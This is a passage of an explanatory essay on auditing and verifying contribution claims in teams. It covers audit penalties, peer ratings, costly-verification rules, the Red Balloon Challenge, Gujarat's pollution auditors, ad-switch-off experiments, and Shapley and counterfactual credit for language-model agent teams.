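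Drawing names at random is the simplest way to reach a given audit probability $p$. In *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016), a supervisor picks $m$ of $n$ workers and examines one piece of work from each, so every worker has at least an $m/n$ chance of being audited. Auditing one of three helpers at random gives $p = 1/3$, and the penalty must then be at least twice the gain from lying. For B's smallest lie in the table, the penalty must be at least 6.4, which is more than B earns by being honest.

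### Penalties that are too small

Many designers can't impose such a penalty. If the most they can do is withhold a helper's reward, a helper who contributed $s$ has $s$ to lose and could gain almost $12 - s$ by claiming enough. The condition then requires $p$ to be about $(12-s)/12$, which is 1/2 for A, 2/3 for B and 5/6 for C. Someone who contributed nothing has nothing to lose, so only certain detection would deter them. The designer doesn't know in advance who that is, so they would have to check everyone.

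A deposit solves this. If each helper puts down 12 units, someone who did nothing stands to lose 12 and gain at most 12, so a 1/2 chance of being caught is enough to deter a false claim. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses deposits for computing tasks. Whoever submits a result posts a bond and loses it if another participant shows that the result is wrong. Challengers may also have to post a bond, which they lose if the challenge fails. This would discourage C from disputing an honest claim by B just to cause trouble. But deposits exclude helpers who don't have the money.

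Future work can also serve as a deposit. If B loses its 4 units of credit and later projects worth another 12 when caught, then $F$ is 16, and catching one lie in six is enough to deter B from lying to gain 3.2. *A Reputation-Based Contract for Repeated Crowdsensing with Costly Verification* (2016) combines random checks with payments that depend on a reporter's record, and finds that the operator can then check less often.

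The designer may have to reward weaker candidates on purpose when there is no deposit and no prospect of future dealings. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2016) studied a prize that goes to one of several candidates, who each know how much good they would do with it. The designer learns the truth afterwards but can take back only a fraction $c$ of the prize's value. For example, an employer can dismiss a new hire who lied but can't recover the salary already paid.

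Giving the prize to the highest claimant fails here. A weak candidate who tells the truth has almost no chance of winning, so it has little to lose by claiming the maximum, and if it wins, it keeps part of the prize even after the penalty. Once weak candidates do this, average candidates have to follow, and then strong ones. Everyone claims the maximum, so the designer is in effect choosing at random.

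To prevent this, the designer must give the weakest honest candidate at least $1-c$ times the best candidate's chance of winning, because a liar gets the best candidate's chance but only $1-c$ of the prize. If the designer can take back 60% of the prize, the weakest candidate needs at least 40% of the best candidate's chance. With few candidates, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's best rule accepts only claims between a floor and a ceiling, and the highest claim wins. With many, a gap between floor and ceiling makes lying too attractive. Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of being below the floor. An honest candidate at the floor wins only if all the others are there too and it wins the draw. Claiming the ceiling makes winning at least 4 times as likely with three candidates, and at least 512 times as likely with ten. When there are many candidates, the designer should therefore ask only whether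 each is above a single threshold. Those who say yes go on a shortlist, those who say no join it with a smaller probability (40% would be enough if the designer can take back 60% of the prize), and a lottery picks the winner.

### When the audit can be wrong

So far the auditor has always been right. Suppose instead that an audit exposes a lie with probability $d$ and wrongly condemns an honest claim with probability $e$. Honest helpers now expect to lose $peF$, and the condition becomes

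$$p \geq \frac{g}{dg + (d-e)F}.$$

If the audit can't distinguish false claims from true ones, so that $d = e$, the penalty drops out of the condition, so no penalty can help. The table uses $d = 0.9$, $e = 0.1$ and a lie worth 3.2, and $p$ is now the probability of an audit.

| Penalty | Least $p$ | Honest claims punished, per 1,000 | Expected loss of an honest helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 53 | 0.21 |
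| 12 | 0.26 | 26 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.39 |

Auditing rarely and setting very large penalties reduces the number of audits, which seems like a good approach if auditors never err. If they sometimes do, this approach punishes fewer honest helpers than more frequent audits with smaller penalties, but those few lose a great deal, and the average honest helper is worse off. Some helpers might claim less than they did to be safe, or not claim at all.

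Honest mistakes by the claimants make this worse. An auditor who punished every overclaim would also punish people who, like many in the sliding-puzzle experiment, had tried to be accurate. A margin of tolerance, say 1 unit either way, would spare people who made small mistakes, but it would also let every helper add 1 unit without penalty.

### Lies that evidence keeps within bounds

Letting agents exaggerate by one unit without penalty does limited damage. If A, B and C contributed 6, 4 and 2 and penalties deter any larger exaggeration, they claim 7, 5 and 3, and dividing a reward of 12 in proportion to their claims gives them 5.6, 4 and 2.4. If the designer subtracts 1 from each claim before dividing the reward, they get exactly 6, 4 and 2, even though all three exaggerated.

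Evidence can set such a limit even without audits, because people who must document a claim can usually stretch the facts but not invent them. In *Self-Ratings and Peer Review*, Baumann (2018) applied this assumption to a contest for a single prize, where each candidate rates itself and the candidates it knows, and can misstate any rating by up to a fixed amount. Baumann's examples are academic peer review and the "360 degree" feedback that companies collect from an employee and the people around them. In a 2013 survey of 112 companies, 34% used such feedback in deciding pay and promotion.

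Take ratings from 0 to 10 and suppose that nobody can stretch one by more than 2.

| Candidate | True quality | Highest possible self-rating | Lowest possible reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group: A | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Strong group: B | 8.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Strong group: C | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Weak group: A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Weak group: B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Weak group: C | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Baumann's rule uses both self-ratings and references, because self-ratings can't separate the strong candidates, who all reach the top of the scale, and references can't separate the weak ones, whose rivals all rate them 0. The candidate with the highest self-rating wins. If several claim a perfect 10, the designer picks the one whose worst reference is highest. Candidate A wins in both groups. Baumann proved that when everyone knows everyone, the best candidate wins in every equilibrium.

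Asking candidates for the truth and then exaggerating on their behalf would be a mistake, because a candidate could still get ahead by exaggerating. Suppose candidates A, B and C have true qualities of 7, 6 and 5, and the designer adds 2 to each self-rating. If A honestly reports 7, it ends up with 9, but B could report 8, which its evidence allows, and end up with 10.

The weak point is the assumption that everyone can exaggerate by the same amount. If A is a 7 and can exaggerate by 2, while B is a 6.5 and can exaggerate by 3, B claims 9.5 to A's 9 and wins. In real teams, persuasive people and those whose work is hard to document can probably exaggerate more.

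References also become unreliable when some candidates don't know each other. Suppose B knows A and C, who don't know each other, and B is clearly the weakest. B can't win, so it loses nothing by giving the better reference to the worse of the two. Baumann shows that a modified rule solves this in some networks if people lie only when it improves their chances. The rule works when everyone knows everyone, or when one person knows everyone and the others know only that person. It can fail in networks between these two extremes, so adding acquaintances sometimes makes the result worse.

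### Following up disagreements

A designer who has collected reports about everyone can use them to choose whom to audit. Rai's *Targeting the Poor Using Community Information* studies this for aid agencies that want to help the poor without paying to inspect every household. Neighbors report on themselves and on one another. If a household claims to be poor but its neighbor says the household is rich, the agency investigates and punishes whoever lied.

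If the agency investigates every disagreement, $p$ is 1 for any lie that an honest neighbor contradicts, so even a small penalty deters it. Since nobody then lies, nobody disagrees and the agency doesn't have to audit anyone, whereas random checks cost the same every year even if all the claims are true. Investigating disagreements also suits a claim by B that C took no part in a project, because C will contradict it.

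Rai found that the savings depend on a fixed budget for each community. If the agency would pay for any number of poor households, two rich neighbors could vouch for each other's poverty and both collect. With a fixed sum, a group can't increase its total by agreeing on what to report, and anyone who would get less has a reason to speak up. A reward of 12 for a project is also a fixed budget. Rai also notes that neighbors' reports don't help if an audit can't verify them.

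The method assumes that people know the facts about one another, and Olckers and Walsh point out that with noisy information a disagreement no longer means that somebody lied. Honest teammates often disagree about credit, as the studies of spouses and co-authors showed, so investigating every disagreement would take a lot of work. One way to narrow the search is to look for people whose reports favor themselves more often than chance would explain. Some random checks are also needed to catch false claims that cause no disagreement, such as B's invented evening of testing alone, which nobody can contradict, or a false story on which all the helpers agree.

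Olckers and Walsh describe two ways to get by with only a few audits. One is used in courses where students grade each other. The instructor grades a few assignments and mixes them in with the others that each student grades. Students don't know which of their grades the instructor can check, so a few audits are enough to check the whole class. Similarly, a designer could establish what happened in one episode that all the helpers saw, and ask them about many episodes without revealing which one can be checked.

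The other comes from a model of criminal networks. The authorities pick a person at random and ask them to name one associate. They investigate both and fine only the one who is more deeply involved, so the first person's best chance of escaping the fine is to name the worst offender they know. If the same rule applied to credit claims, B would name the teammate it suspects of the largest overclaim. The rule uses what helpers know about one another without paying them for it, though B would have to be willing to accuse a friend.

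### One prize and costly checks

Audits also raise the question of when checking a claim is worth the cost. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, considered a designer who gives an indivisible prize, such as a research grant, to one of several agents and can't charge for it. Each agent $i$ knows the value $t_i$ that the designer would get from choosing it. The designer can learn $t_i$ with certainty at a cost $c_i$.

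Always checking the highest claimant, and refusing the prize to a liar, makes honesty safe. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain how to save on checks from there:

1. If every claim is below the cost of a check, checking can't be worthwhile. The designer can give the prize to somebody without looking.
2. That somebody can always be the same agent, chosen in advance. This is the *favored agent*.
3. If only the favored agent claims a high value, the designer doesn't have to check it, because it would have won anyway.

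The resulting rule sets a threshold for an agent's reported value minus the cost of checking it. If no agent other than the favored one has a net report above the threshold, the designer gives the favored agent the prize without checking anyone. Otherwise, the designer checks the agent with the highest net report, which may be the favored agent, and gives it the prize if the report is true. No agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report, because any other agent must pass a check to win, and the favored agent's report affects the outcome only when it must pass one too. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that no rule does better than the best rule of this kind, and that the only others that do as well choose at random between equally good versions of it.

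To find the threshold for a favored agent $i$, the designer solves

$$E[t_i] = E[\max(t_i, t_i^*)] - c_i$$

for $t_i^*$ and subtracts $c_i$. At that point the designer is indifferent between giving $i$ the prize unchecked and paying for a check to find out whether someone else deserves it more.

Suppose each of three helpers is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 12, and a check costs 1.5. Then $t_i^*$ is 6 and the threshold is 4.5. If A is the favored agent, B or C must report more than 6 to trigger a check.

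| Rule | How often the designer checks | Average value minus the cost of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pick anyone, never check | Never | 6 |
| Check the highest claim every time | Always | 7.5 |
| Favored agent, threshold 4.5 | 75% of the time | 7.69 |

The gain over checking every time is small here, and the rule sometimes gives A the prize when B or C deserves it more. A designer who cares about fair credit might reasonably choose to check every time.

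Other things being equal, the designer should favor an agent who is expensive to check, has better prospects or is more predictable, so being favored is not a judgment of merit. The favored agent may also rarely win. In one example in the paper, a rival who is cheap to check nearly always reports a value above the threshold, and the favored agent gets the prize slightly more than 1% of the time.

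Later papers change what the designer knows or how many checks the designer can make. In *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022), the designer plans for the worst case. Favoring one agent is still optimal, and the favored agent is the one whose lowest possible value is highest. Never checking anyone does equally well in that worst case. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) limits the number of checks. The best rule then makes honesty optimal only on average over what the others might report, so an agent who knew their reports might want to lie.

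### The Red Balloon Challenge

In 2009 the United States defense research agency DARPA placed ten red balloons around the country and offered 40,000 dollars to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in under nine hours by sharing the reward along chains of recruiters. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), the finder of each balloon received 2,000 dollars, whoever recruited the finder received 1,000, that person's recruiter received 500, and the amount kept halving along the chain. The total for each balloon never exceeds 4,000 dollars, and the team gave what was left to charity.

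This is credit by convention, since nobody asked whether the balloon would have been found without a given recruiter. The finder gets 2,000 however long the chain is, so finders have no reason to conceal who recruited them, as the winning team noted in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010). But they can gain by inventing recruits. A finder who "recruits" a false identity and reports the balloon under that name collects 3,000. With two false identities, the finder collects 3,500 and the real recruiter's share falls from 1,000 to 250.

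False sightings were a bigger problem on the day. Of the 186 reports that reached the team, 124 were wrong, some by mistake and some through sabotage. The team had to sort them out itself, by comparing locations and contacting participants. Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, asked how to get recruiters to do this instead. In their model, anyone who receives a report from a recruit can check it at a cost $k$ or pass it on unchecked. A recruiter who passes on a false report pays a penalty $F$. If a fraction $f$ of reports is false, checking is worthwhile when

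$$F \geq \frac{k}{f}.$$

If a check costs 20 dollars and two thirds of reports are false, a penalty of 30 dollars is enough to cover the cost of checking on average. If only a tenth are false, the penalty must be 200 dollars. The penalty must be higher when fewer reports are false because fewer checks result in a penalty.

The reward must also be large enough for recruiters to take part. A recruiter earns money only from true reports, so its share of the reward, multiplied by the fraction of reports that are true, must cover the cost of a check. At the MIT team's rates, a recruiter could expect a third of 1,000 dollars per report, which would cover a check costing up to 333 dollars.

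Naroditskiy and colleagues then asked which division of the reward pays for checking most cheaply. Let $x_j$ be the fraction that the $j$th person in a chain must pass back to their recruiter. If person $j$ finds the balloon, the recruiter keeps

$$x_j(1 - x_{j-1})$$

of the whole reward. Passing back half each time gives every recruiter a quarter. The balloon could turn up at any point in the chain, so what matters is the smallest share that any recruiter might get. Suppose some other division guaranteed every recruiter a share $s$ above a quarter. Then $x_j$ is at least $s/(1 - x_{j-1})$. Because $x(1-x)$ is never more than a quarter, this is at least $4s$ times $x_{j-1}$. As $4s$ is greater than 1, the fractions grow at every step and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The half split that the MIT team had chosen without this analysis is therefore optimal in the model.

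The model treats false reports as errors that no incentive can prevent, and it assumes that a recruiter's check is always right. It does not cover saboteurs or sybils. A finder that is its own recruiter will approve its own report, and a newly invented identity has no money to pay a penalty.

Some of the same researchers later entered the Tag Challenge, a search for five "suspects" in five cities on two continents. According to UC San Diego's *Making Crowdsourcing More Reliable*, they offered 500 dollars for a winning photograph and 100 dollars to whoever recruited the photographer. They found three suspects within 12 hours, while the closest rival found one. That is a good result, but it hardly tests the half split, because the recruiter's reward was only a fifth of the photographer's.

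### Who checks the auditor?

Auditors are also paid for what they report, and if they earn money only when they find a false claim, their income depends on other people lying. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) notes that the reward for finding an error must then also cover the checks that find nothing. If a check costs 1 unit and one claim in 20 is false, the reward must be at least 20 units. The reward has to rise as lying becomes rarer. If nobody lied, auditors would have no reason to check, and people could gain by lying again.

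*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* describes honest results as an equilibrium because challenging any false claim is profitable. This is convincing when somebody already knows that the claim is false, as C does when B denies C's work. But if challengers must pay 1 to check a claim, a reward of 12 from the liar's bond covers their costs on average only if at least one claim in 12 is false.

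Paying auditors a salary avoids this problem but permits laziness, and having the audited party pay them is worse. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly report by a private auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one for a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't measuring everything.

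The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
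- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system. For particles in smoke, auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were below the limit by no more than a quarter of its value, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

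Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and their reports were more truthful where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The regulator had the power to punish factories, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten.

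The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who wants the factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if somebody rechecks a few readings, and an auditor assigned by the regulator won't take the measurements if the fee is too low. The rechecks were probably a stronger deterrent than the 20% rate suggests. If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor who makes ten visits has only an 11% chance of escaping them all.

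The colleges could also have been careless or corrupt, but they were certified for a different class of factory, so they never competed for these audits. A designer doesn't need an endless chain of inspectors if the last one has no stake in the answer. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) to test an inspector directly by secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. A designer could do this by mixing a claim it knows to be false with the real ones.

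Gujarat's regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that auditors there must now be assigned at random. But the experiment did not eliminate false reports. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' smoke readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' own readings.

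## Testing who caused the beneficiary's gain

Nobody can measure a helper's contribution directly, the way Gujarat's auditors measured chimney emissions, because it depends on what would have happened without the helper. A verifier can establish that a helper acted, that the beneficiary gained, or that the act caused the gain, but proving the first two does not prove the third.

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers whose invoices fall due on the 30th. On the 28th, B sends each of them a reminder. In the following week 800 customers pay, compared with 100 in the week before, and B claims credit for 700 payments.

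The mail server's log confirms that B sent the reminders, and the company's bank statement confirms that payments rose by 700 over the previous week's baseline, to 800. But most people pay an invoice when it falls due. If 750 of those customers would have paid that week anyway, the reminders caused only 50 payments. More careful record-keeping wouldn't reveal this, since both records are already correct. Likewise, the signed ledgers of file-sharing networks and the click reports of advertisers prove at best that an act took place.

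### Withholding help at random

The most direct test is to leave some people without help and see how they get on:

1. List the occasions for help and decide what to measure, here whether a customer pays within a week.
2. Draw at random which customers will get no reminder.
3. Let B remind the others, and treat everyone alike in all other respects.
4. Subtract the share who paid without a reminder from the share who paid with one.

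The random draw makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If 80% of the reminded customers pay and 75% of the others do, the reminders raised payments by 5 percentage points, or 50 per 1,000 customers. This is an average, so the test can't show which 50 customers paid because of B.

Chance can easily hide so small a difference. With 100 customers in each group, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 6 points. Designers of experiments usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each group then needs about

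$$7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

customers, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares who pay with and without help. That comes to 1,090 per group here, and an effect half as large would require about four times as many.

A large sample doesn't fix every error. B might quietly remind some customers who were supposed to get no reminder, which would make its contribution look too small. The measurement might also stop too soon. If the reminders only persuaded people to pay this week instead of next, the company gained a week's use of the money rather than 50 extra payments.

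### eBay switches off its advertisements

Advertisers face this problem on a large scale. Search engines charge for each click on an ad, and many companies buy ads on searches for their own names. A person who types "eBay" was probably going to eBay anyway, and the search results include a free link to the site. If that person clicks the ad and buys something, an advertiser relying on click logs will credit the ad with the sale.

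Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested these credits by having eBay stop advertising. eBay first switched off the ads for its own name on Microsoft's search engine, MSN, but kept buying them on Google. Blake and colleagues report in the supplement that clicks from MSN to eBay were 5.6% lower afterwards, but clicks from Google had declined too. After allowing for this seasonal decline, the loss was only about 0.5%, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the ads' effect about tenfold. Nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad had used a free link instead.

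Ads for other search terms, such as the name of a product, could reach people who weren't thinking of eBay. eBay tested these ads by switching them off in some regions of the United States and keeping them on in others. New and infrequent customers did buy more because of the ads, but most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers who would have bought anyway. The average return was about −63%, or roughly 37 cents back for each dollar spent. According to Blake and colleagues, earlier non-experimental methods gave inflated estimates because people who already intend to buy are also more likely to search and click.

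*A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* (Goette, Coviello and Gneezy, 2017) describes a similar experiment with a very different result. The researchers switched off the ads that Edmunds.com, a car-shopping site, bought for searches on its name, and more than half of the paid traffic disappeared. In a VoxEU column, they suggest that the missing visitors probably went to competitors who had bid for ads on "Edmunds".

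The two results are consistent. An ad contributes little when the user would find the company anyway, and a good deal when a rival would otherwise take its place. The dispute is about how far one company's result applies to others, and Edmunds may well be the more typical case.

### Replaying a task without one helper

When the work runs on a computer, a designer can often repeat it instead of withholding help from a real person:

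1. Save the starting point, run the task with all the helpers and score the result.
2. Return to the same starting point and run the task without B.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.
4. Repeat the comparison if the results vary from run to run.

Testing all $n$ helpers requires $n + 1$ different runs, one with everyone and one without each helper in turn. Three helpers need 4 runs and twenty need 21, before any repeats. Repeats matter because language models can answer the same question differently each time. If the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 units, the difference between two single runs has a typical error of 2.8, more than C's whole contribution of 2 in the running example. Averaging 50 pairs of runs reduces the error to 0.4.

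If the process can't run without B, the designer can replace B with another agent, but the test then measures how much better B is than the substitute.

Some systems supply the comparison without extra work. In the router example from Ben-Gal and Tong, the program uses agent 2's answer a fifth of the time, and the result then shows what the system would have achieved without agent 1. Because these results are rare, the designer counts each one five times. This makes the estimate noisy, since in 100 tasks it depends on about 20 results, and each lucky or unlucky one also counts five times.

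Ben-Gal and Tong used contribution estimates to train agents on school mathematics problems. The usual alternative is to give every agent the team's reward, which is correct on average but mixes each agent's performance with the other agents' luck. Subtracting an estimate of what the others would have earned removes some of that luck, though errors in the estimate add noise. In a preregistered experiment with nine agents, the team learned faster with a contribution signal than with the shared reward. With three agents, the training results showed no clear difference between the methods, perhaps because there was less luck from other agents to remove.

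### Sampling coalitions

Exact Shapley values for $n$ helpers require $2^n - 1$ different runs, one for every possible group: 7 for three helpers and 15 for four. That soon becomes impractical, so for larger teams the designer can sample:

1. Draw a random order of the helpers.
2. Add them one at a time, running the task after each addition.
3. Credit each helper with the rise in the score when it joins.
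4. Repeat with new orders and average the results.

With twenty helpers, 500 orders take at most 10,000 runs. The estimate's accuracy depends on how much a helper's added gain varies between orders. Take the safe where A holds one key and B and C hold duplicates of the other. B adds 12 units if it joins after A and before C, which happens in one of the six possible orders, and otherwise adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 2, but its added gain has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If every run is scored perfectly, the standard error is about 1 after 20 sampled orders, half the value itself, and falls to 0.2 after 500.

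*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical effect of this dilution. Three agents based on GPT-5 discuss a patient's symptoms and rank possible rare diseases. The system gives credit for individual remarks and turns the best quarter of them into short written lessons, which it shows the agents in later cases. The researchers compared three ways of assigning the credit.

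| Source of credit | Correct disease ranked first | Correct disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each remark | 39% | 75% |
| Rerun with the remark left blank | 40% | 74% |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 35% | 75% |

The sampled Shapley values tended to favor remarks that kept the discussion coherent over those that settled the diagnosis. Hu and colleagues explain that a decisive remark matters a great deal in some groups and little in others, so averaging reduces its credit, while a mildly helpful remark gets a little credit in every group. However, the experiment tests which credits select useful lessons, not which are fair. Hu and colleagues still recommend Shapley values when fairness is the priority and the budget covers enough runs.

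### Three experiments with language-model teams

Other researchers published methods in 2026 for assigning credit within teams of language-model agents. The main methods below compute credit from what the agents produced rather than from their own reports, so an agent can't gain credit just by claiming a larger contribution.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied pairs in which a Thinker works out an approach to a mathematics problem and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers the same problem without the Thinker's notes. The Thinker's raw credit is 1 if the pair is right and the Solver alone is wrong, 0 if both are right, and −1 if the pair is wrong and the Solver alone is right. The solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so the Thinker can't raise its credit by making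 that attempt fail.

The same test can't measure the Solver's contribution, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. The Solver's reward therefore combines the pair's result with its solo result.

The table shows the percentage of problems that pairs solved after training on either a shared reward or this counterfactual credit. MATH500 and AMC23 are sets of test problems.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, counterfactual | AMC23, shared | AMC23, counterfactual |
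|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The evidence for counterfactual credit is promising but modest. All four models improved on MATH500, but only by 1 to 2.2 points. Scores on AMC23 changed more, but some rose and others fell, and the test is so short that 12.5 points is five problems. Another model, trained with a different algorithm, scored lower on MATH500 with counterfactual credit (84.4%) than without it (87.0%). The method also uses more computation than a shared reward, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

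The same paper includes a method in which the agents, the Thinker and the Solver, do score themselves and each other. These scores shift an agent's reward by at most 0.2. The rest depends on an external check, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. An agent with a larger share of the credit also takes more of the blame when the answer is wrong. The rule isn't impartial, but an agent can't make up for a wrong answer by overstating its contribution. The method's results were also mixed.

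Better training results don't prove that the credits were right. Jiang and colleagues checked the credits more directly by comparing exact Shapley values with several methods that need less computation. Three agents worked separately on parts of 50 medical questions, and a language model scored their combined answers against a list of criteria. The comparison measured how closely each method's ranking of the agents matched the Shapley ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

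| Method | Scorings per question | Agreement with Shapley | Agreement when every agent has a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 4 | 0.575 | 0 |
| One overall judgment by a language model | 1 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Tracing support through the transcript | 1 | 0.814 | 0.814 |

When every agent had a duplicate, the removal test gave all of them zero, so it couldn't rank them. Even without duplicates, it missed overlapping contributions. In one case the Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0, while the removal test gave 0, 8 and 0.

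Tracing, Jiang and colleagues' own method, did best among those that need little compute, but it made some mistakes. In one case, agents A and B both recognized a parasitic skin disease. The criterion required saying that the symptoms "may indicate" the disease. The model doing the tracing rejected B's statement because it gave a definite diagnosis, so A got all the credit.

The exact Shapley values were also an imperfect standard. When the language model scored the same answers three times, its scores were inconsistent on 5% of the criteria for the full team's answer, and on 22% of the criteria for at least one group of agents. Jiang and colleagues left the doubtful criteria out of the main comparison, so these errors would matter more in ordinary use.

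They also compared each agent's credit with the damage done by putting false statements into its output. Corrupting agents with more credit usually did more damage, but corrupting some agents with little credit could still ruin the result. Corrupting an agent's output is therefore a poor substitute for removing the agent when measuring how much it contributed.

Rerunning the task is unnecessary when the team's product is a list. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had agents search software manuals for passages that contradicted each other. The researchers had planted the contradictions, so they knew the right answers. The team's result was its members' combined list of claims, so the researchers could find out what a smaller group would have achieved by deleting the other members' claims and scoring the rest. They then used these scores to calculate each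 agent's Shapley value.

This splits the credit for a finding among the agents who reported it and penalizes only the agent who made a wrong claim. In one of their examples, a true finding earns four times as much as a wrong claim loses, which I score as 4 points and −1. Agent 1 reports two true findings, agent 2 reports one of the same findings and a wrong claim, and agent 3 reports three wrong claims.

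| Agent | Paid for its own list | Paid the team's score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The team's combined list is worth 4 points, and only the Shapley values add up to that total. Under the team's score, agent 3 gets as much credit as the agents who found something.

He and colleagues trained small language models under each rule, mixing the Shapley credit with the team's overall score. In teams of four on new material, 58.4% of the claims were correct after training on Shapley credit, compared with 33.3% before training, 15.3% after training on the team's score and 12.2% after training on individual success. The agents trained on Shapley credit also found the most contradictions, but only 9.2% of them. The improvement in accuracy is large, but the task is unusually favorable because every claim is plainly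 right or wrong.

Comparing lists doesn't show when agent 2 found a contradiction only because of a message from agent 1. He and colleagues therefore pass half of each agent's positive share to the agents whose messages it cited. But a citation is itself a report about another agent's contribution, and an agent that leaves it out keeps the whole share. In one version of the task, where each agent could open only some of the documents, Shapley shares produced about the same improvement with or without the citation payments. A designer worried about concealment could drop those payments, but agents might then have less reason to help one another.

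### When the test itself misleads

Taking a helper away can change what everyone else does. *The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors* describes an experiment with essentially the same design as eBay's. When one company switched off the ads for its own name, a rival's ad moved into the top position. The result therefore combines the effect of losing the company's ad with the effect of the rival's higher position. That is the right figure for a company deciding whether to keep advertising, because the rival would also move up if the company stopped. It is less suitable for describing who did what on a particular day. For that, a designer can hold the others' actions fixed or trace the record of the one run that took place.

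Teammates can also exploit the test. If A and C know that B is absent, they can work harder and make B look unnecessary. B might save its best effort for when it knows the designer is measuring. Choosing the test occasions at random and keeping them secret makes this harder for B, but people who work side by side will notice when B is absent. With software, the designer can replay saved outputs so that nobody can react, although this also leaves out genuine adjustments to B's absence.

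Withholding help harms the beneficiary. In the reminder test, 1,090 customers go without and the company loses about 55 payments. It can reduce the loss by making the groups unequal. If one customer in ten gets no reminder, the test needs about 6,400 customers in all for the same chance of detecting the effect, but only 640 go without and the company loses about 32 payments. When help is urgent, withholding it from even a few people may be unacceptable. But when there isn't enough help to go round, some people have to wait anyway, and drawing lots for who comes first is a fair way to choose that also lets the effect be measured without withholding any more help.

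After A repairs the heating on a cold morning, nobody can rerun that morning without A to see whether B would have come at ten. The designer can test similar repairs to learn what A contributes on average, which may be enough to set A's pay over a year but doesn't settle an argument about that morning. Teams of software agents are easier to test because the designer can save the starting point and rerun the task from there, provided the task didn't involve people or events outside the computer.

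Finally, whoever runs the test may want a particular result. If B chooses which customers go without reminders, it can pick the ones who never pay, and its reminders will look highly effective. A company that sells advertising has a similar interest in experiments on its own ads. Having someone with no stake in the result make the random draw and handle the outcome data removes the easiest ways to cheat. This safeguard doesn't help if a language model scores the work and misjudges answers in the same way the agents do.

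### Using a few tests to correct many reports

Tests are expensive and reports are cheap, so it makes sense to test a few jobs and use the results to correct the claims about the rest. Suppose B does 400 jobs and states its contribution to each. After B has submitted its claims, the designer picks 25 jobs at random and replays them without B. Let $\bar{r}$ be B's average claim over all the jobs, $\bar{r}_T$ its average claim on the tested jobs, and $\bar{y}_T$ the average contribution that the tests found. A corrected estimate of B's average contribution is

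$$\bar{y}_T + (\bar{r} - \bar{r}_T).$$

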